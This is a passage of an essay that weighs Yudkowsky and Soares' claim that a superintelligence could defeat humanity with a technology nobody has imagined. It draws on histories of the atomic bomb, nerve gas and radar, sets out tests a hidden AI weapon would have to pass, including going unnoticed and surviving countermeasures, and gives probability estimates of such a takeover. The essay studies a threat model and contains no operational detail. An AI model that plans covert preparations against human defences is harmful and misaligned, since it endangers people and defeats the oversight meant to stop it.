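Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that limits on known methods do not apply to unknown ones. Chemists in 1930 could have correctly calculated how much energy an explosive could release by rearranging atoms into new molecules. That limit would not have applied to nuclear weapons, because splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium releases about 20 million times as much energy as detonating a kilogram of TNT. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives".

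The bomb still obeyed the conservation of energy. The most useful limits, like this one, apply to every method. Whatever an AI invents, it cannot send a signal faster than light, know the result of a coin toss before it happens, or build its first machine with tools that do not yet exist.

### Weapons that people saw coming

Pimpale expects that the first usable weapon of this kind will probably be something people have already imagined. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives a reason to expect this: the same laws of physics constrain people and superintelligences, so a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar even if they are better than ours.

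Time pressure also favours familiar designs. RAND's *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) notes that new technologies require enormous infrastructure and repeated failures before they fulfil their promise. An AI in a hurry would therefore have reason to choose a technology for which the parts, data and factories already exist. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such an AI would learn more from each experiment, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. This could save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much.

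History partly supports Pimpale. In *The World Set Free* (1914), the novelist H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities, 31 years before Hiroshima. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. But Wells did not know how to release the energy, and his bombs kept exploding for days. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Scientists did not discover that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. A government that took Wells seriously in 1914 could have guessed that its cities would become vulnerable, but it would not have known to monitor uranium mines.

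Experts have also missed weapons that others had foreseen. Engineers had been writing about liquid-fuelled rockets for decades before the V-2, but Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, doubted reports of a large German rocket partly because he assumed it would use solid fuel.

Nerve gas is a better example of a surprise. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the first nerve agent, tabun, in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Germany made about 12,000 tons of it in secret, and the Allies did not understand what it was until they examined captured shells in April 1945. Germany never used nerve gas in the war, partly because it suspected that the Allies had similar weapons and feared retaliation. But tabun was still a poison gas, though a more lethal one, and armies had been preparing for gas attacks since 1915.

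These examples favour Pimpale if "imagined" means that somebody had described roughly what the weapon would do, but favour Yudkowsky and Soares if it means that somebody had understood how it would work. People also imagine many weapons that never appear. In 1935, the British Air Ministry asked the engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could serve as a death ray. His team calculated that they could not, and he suggested using them to detect aircraft instead, which led to Britain's radar network. All of the inventors in these examples were human, so the examples are uncertain evidence about a mind that might search in very different places.

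### What an unnamed weapon would still have to do

An unknown technology would have to pass the same five tests as a known one. Its inventor would have to start with existing laboratories and factories, which would limit how fast it could be deployed. To work at scale, the weapon would need enough energy and materials to reach its targets, or a way to make the targets destroy themselves. The preparations would have to go unnoticed, and the effects would have to withstand crude countermeasures such as disconnecting computers or staying indoors.

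Someone who leaves the weapon unnamed will find completeness the hardest test to avoid. To stop a missile submarine from retaliating, an attacker has to destroy or disable it, interfere with its crew, equipment or orders, or persuade its government not to fire. An unknown technology might do one of these things in a completely new way. But defenders can make several kinds of attack harder without identifying the weapon, by varying their equipment, checking it before the submarine sails, and giving the crew instructions that don't depend on a radio message.

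Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines need not have a fatal flaw that would give people a fair chance. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine the films that dodos might have made about the human invasion of Mauritius, in which the humans freeze in despair and the dodos peck them to death. This is a fair warning against wishful thinking. But the five tests do not assume that the attacker has a flaw, because they describe how much any attacker would have to do to defeat people who, unlike the dodos, have submarines and other technology.

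### How much probability the argument can support

Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent chance that a decisive technology is within a superintelligence's reach. If people would have had a 90 percent chance of thinking of such a technology, their failure to do so lowers the estimate to about 9 percent. If they would have had only a 10 percent chance, it lowers the estimate to about 47 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to prefer the second assumption, but it shows only that people's failure to think of such a technology is weak evidence against one. They still need a separate reason to accept the initial 50 percent estimate.

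The history of military technology is one possible starting point, though a crude one. None of Krepinevich's ten or so military revolutions let its first user conquer the world with a single technology. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. It assumes that, before seeing any evidence, every possible rate of success is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is

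*k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1)

If ten past revolutions failed to produce a decisive technology, the chance that the next one does is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. If a superintelligence could go through three revolutions before its rivals caught up, the chance that at least one would produce a decisive technology would be 21 percent. With ten revolutions, it would be 48 percent. If the superintelligence then had an even chance of building the technology before anyone stopped it, these figures would halve to about 4, 11 and 24 percent.

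The exact numbers are not very reliable. Different starting assumptions could easily make the first figure several times smaller, and a superintelligence might produce changes much larger than any in Krepinevich's list. But given the calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that an AI could make a great deal of progress in secret while everyone else stood still. The earlier evidence on defenders with their own AI makes this doubtful but does not rule it out.

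According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That estimate covers every way an AI might kill people, including takeovers that use allies, persuasion or many ordinary weapons. An unnamed technology cannot justify such confidence, because every step leading to its use would have to be almost certain. Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so a person who thinks the risk is 5 percent could still support the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But that person could not say that humanity's defeat is easy to predict.
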